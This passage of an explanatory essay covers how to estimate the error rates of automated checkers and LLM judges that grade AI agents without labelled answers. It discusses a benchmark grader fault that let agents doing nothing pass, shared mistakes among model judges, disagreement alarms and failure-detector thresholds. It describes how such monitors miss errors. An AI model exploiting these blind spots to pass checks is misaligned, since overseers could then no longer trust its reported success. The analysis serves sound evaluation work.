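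The audit also measured the effect of a known fault. To work out the correct result, the grader resets the database and carries out the correct actions, but it doesn't put the agent's version back. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own first grading, but Chen's software had graded each run again after it ended, and so had compared the correct result with itself. Even an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database comparison. Planting one run that accomplishes nothing is therefore enough to expose a checker that isn't examining the agent's work. Across 4,320 runs, correcting the fault reduced the success rate from 94.3 to 65.5 percent, and the top-scoring agent fell to third place.

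### Estimating error rates from several checkers

A statistical method can estimate checkers' error rates without any graded answers. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published it in 1980 for medical tests. It requires two checkers and two groups of answers with different error rates, such as answers about returns and answers about deliveries.

Each answer can be flagged by both checkers, by only one of them or by neither. This gives four shares for each group. Since they add up to 1, three of them are independent, and the two groups together provide six known numbers. There are also six unknowns. Two are the groups' error rates, θ₁ and θ₂. The others are each checker's sensitivity, u, which is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity, v, which is the share of correct answers it leaves alone. For group k, for example, the share that both checkers flag is

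θₖu₁u₂ + (1 − θₖ)(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂).

Six equations can determine six unknowns, except that the equations fit equally well if "right" and "wrong" are swapped. An operator can rule out the swapped solution by assuming that the checkers do better than chance, which *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) expresses as u + v > 1.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the method on two trained classifiers by comparing its estimated error rates with the true ones. For one classifier, the estimates were 10.1 and 45.3 percent, against true rates of 13.2 and 45.1 percent. For the other, they were 4.4 and 31.0 percent, against true rates of 3.1 and 21.1 percent. Three of the four estimates were within about 3 percentage points of the true rate, but the fourth was almost 10 points too high.

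The method assumes that each checker is equally accurate in both groups and that the checkers make their mistakes independently. If the second checker is a copy of the first, the two always agree, and the equations have a simple solution in which both are perfect. The text checker and its copy would appear to have a recall of 100 percent instead of 27 percent.

Checkers that share a policy store have a less obvious version of this problem. In the example, the store covers only 200 of the 500 wrong answers. Suppose two checkers each catch 134 of those 200, independently of each other, and raise no false alarms. They will have about 90 catches in common. The method then estimates the total number of errors as

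134 × 134 ÷ 90 ≈ 200,

and each checker's recall as 67 percent. It counts the 300 uncovered errors as correct answers, because neither checker ever flags them.

Language models from different developers also share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The correct label for each pair was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their mistakes were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models labeled a pair as a contradiction when most people didn't. In an error detector, such mistakes would be false alarms that every model used as a checker would confirm.

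Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' mistakes, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine models and a φ of 0.39, this is about 2.2. The Dawid–Skene method (1979), which estimates several judges' error rates from their labels alone, also assumes independence. Even with access to the correct labels, neither it nor weighted voting closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the models would probably have lower error rates on a plainly worded returns policy, but that wouldn't make their remaining errors independent.

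### What disagreement can prove

The disagreement rate between two checkers limits how accurate they can both be, whether or not their errors are independent. If they disagree about 300 of 1,000 answers, at least one is wrong each time, so at least one has made 150 or more mistakes. They therefore can't both be more than 85 percent accurate.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every label. A program then checks every possible combination of label totals in the unknown answer key. If no combination would allow all the judges to meet the minimum, at least one has fallen short.

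In the paper's example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and labelled each pair "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". One grader chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), a longer paper by the same author, concludes that the alarm would go off for any required accuracy above 46 percent.

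The published totals don't support that figure. If the answer key contains 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, the first grader could have been right about 5 of the As, 10 of the Bs and all 4 ties, and the second about 4 of the As, all 15 Bs and 3 of the ties. Both would then be at least two-thirds (about 67 percent) accurate on every label. If the required accuracy were any higher, the key could contain at most 5 As, 14 Bs and 4 ties, only 23 of the 25 pairs. A correct alarm should therefore first go off when the requirement is just above two-thirds.

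The method still works with the corrected figure, but its bound can be far from the truth. Human experts found 7 ties, and one of these graders was right about only 1 of them. The alarm also doesn't show which judge is at fault or which answers are wrong, and it doesn't go off when all the judges make the same mistakes.

Corrada-Emmanuel points out that a proposed answer key can be added to the comparison as another judge. A shop could add its anchors in the same way. If the alarm sounded only after that, the shop would know that its checkers and anchors couldn't all be as accurate as it required, but it would still have to investigate which of them had failed.

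### Thresholds set on trusted runs

Some detectors set their alarm threshold without any examples of failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes one for agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. It scores each run by how far the numbers inside the agent's language model are from their average in "trusted" successful runs. The threshold is the score that 10 percent of the trusted runs exceed, so about 10 percent of future successful runs should raise an alarm if they resemble the trusted ones. Naagarajan and Streif call it label-free because no failure label affects its settings.

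But calling runs "trusted" also requires a label, because someone or something has to establish that they succeeded. In the main experiment, tau-bench's grader identified 64 successes among 660 runs. Naagarajan and Streif expect a company to recognise successes from later outcomes. For a shop, the easiest outcome to use is the absence of a complaint, but a customer wrongly told she has 60 days to return an item may have no reason to complain until the shop refuses her parcel weeks later.

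To see how much such mistakes matter, Naagarajan and Streif added failures to the trusted set. With 30 percent failures, the detector still ranked runs as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.84 before. A version that compared the text of the runs fell from 0.86 to 0.75. However, AUROC measures only the ranking, and failures in the trusted set can still shift the threshold. Suppose 100 trusted runs include 10 unnoticed failures, which have the 10 highest scores. They use up the 10 percent allowance, so the threshold rises above every genuine success, and the detector misses more failures than intended.

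Runs with a clearly good outcome may also be easier than average. If the trusted set is mostly simple refunds, the detector may flag far more than 10 percent of the correct answers to harder questions.

Setting the threshold also doesn't establish recall, the share of failures the detector catches. A version that combined several signals caught 63 percent of failures at the 10 percent false-alarm setting, but Naagarajan and Streif needed the benchmark's labels to measure this. They calculate that its precision would be 25 percent if 5 percent of runs failed and 6 percent if only 1 percent did. A company without labels wouldn't know its failure rate, so it couldn't tell which precision applied.

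A shop could get both its trusted set and its error estimates from one random audit. If reviewers grade 400 answers and find 380 right and 20 wrong, the shop can use the 380 to set the threshold, without assuming that an answer was right because no customer complained. It can use the other 20 to make a rough first estimate of how many errors the detector catches.
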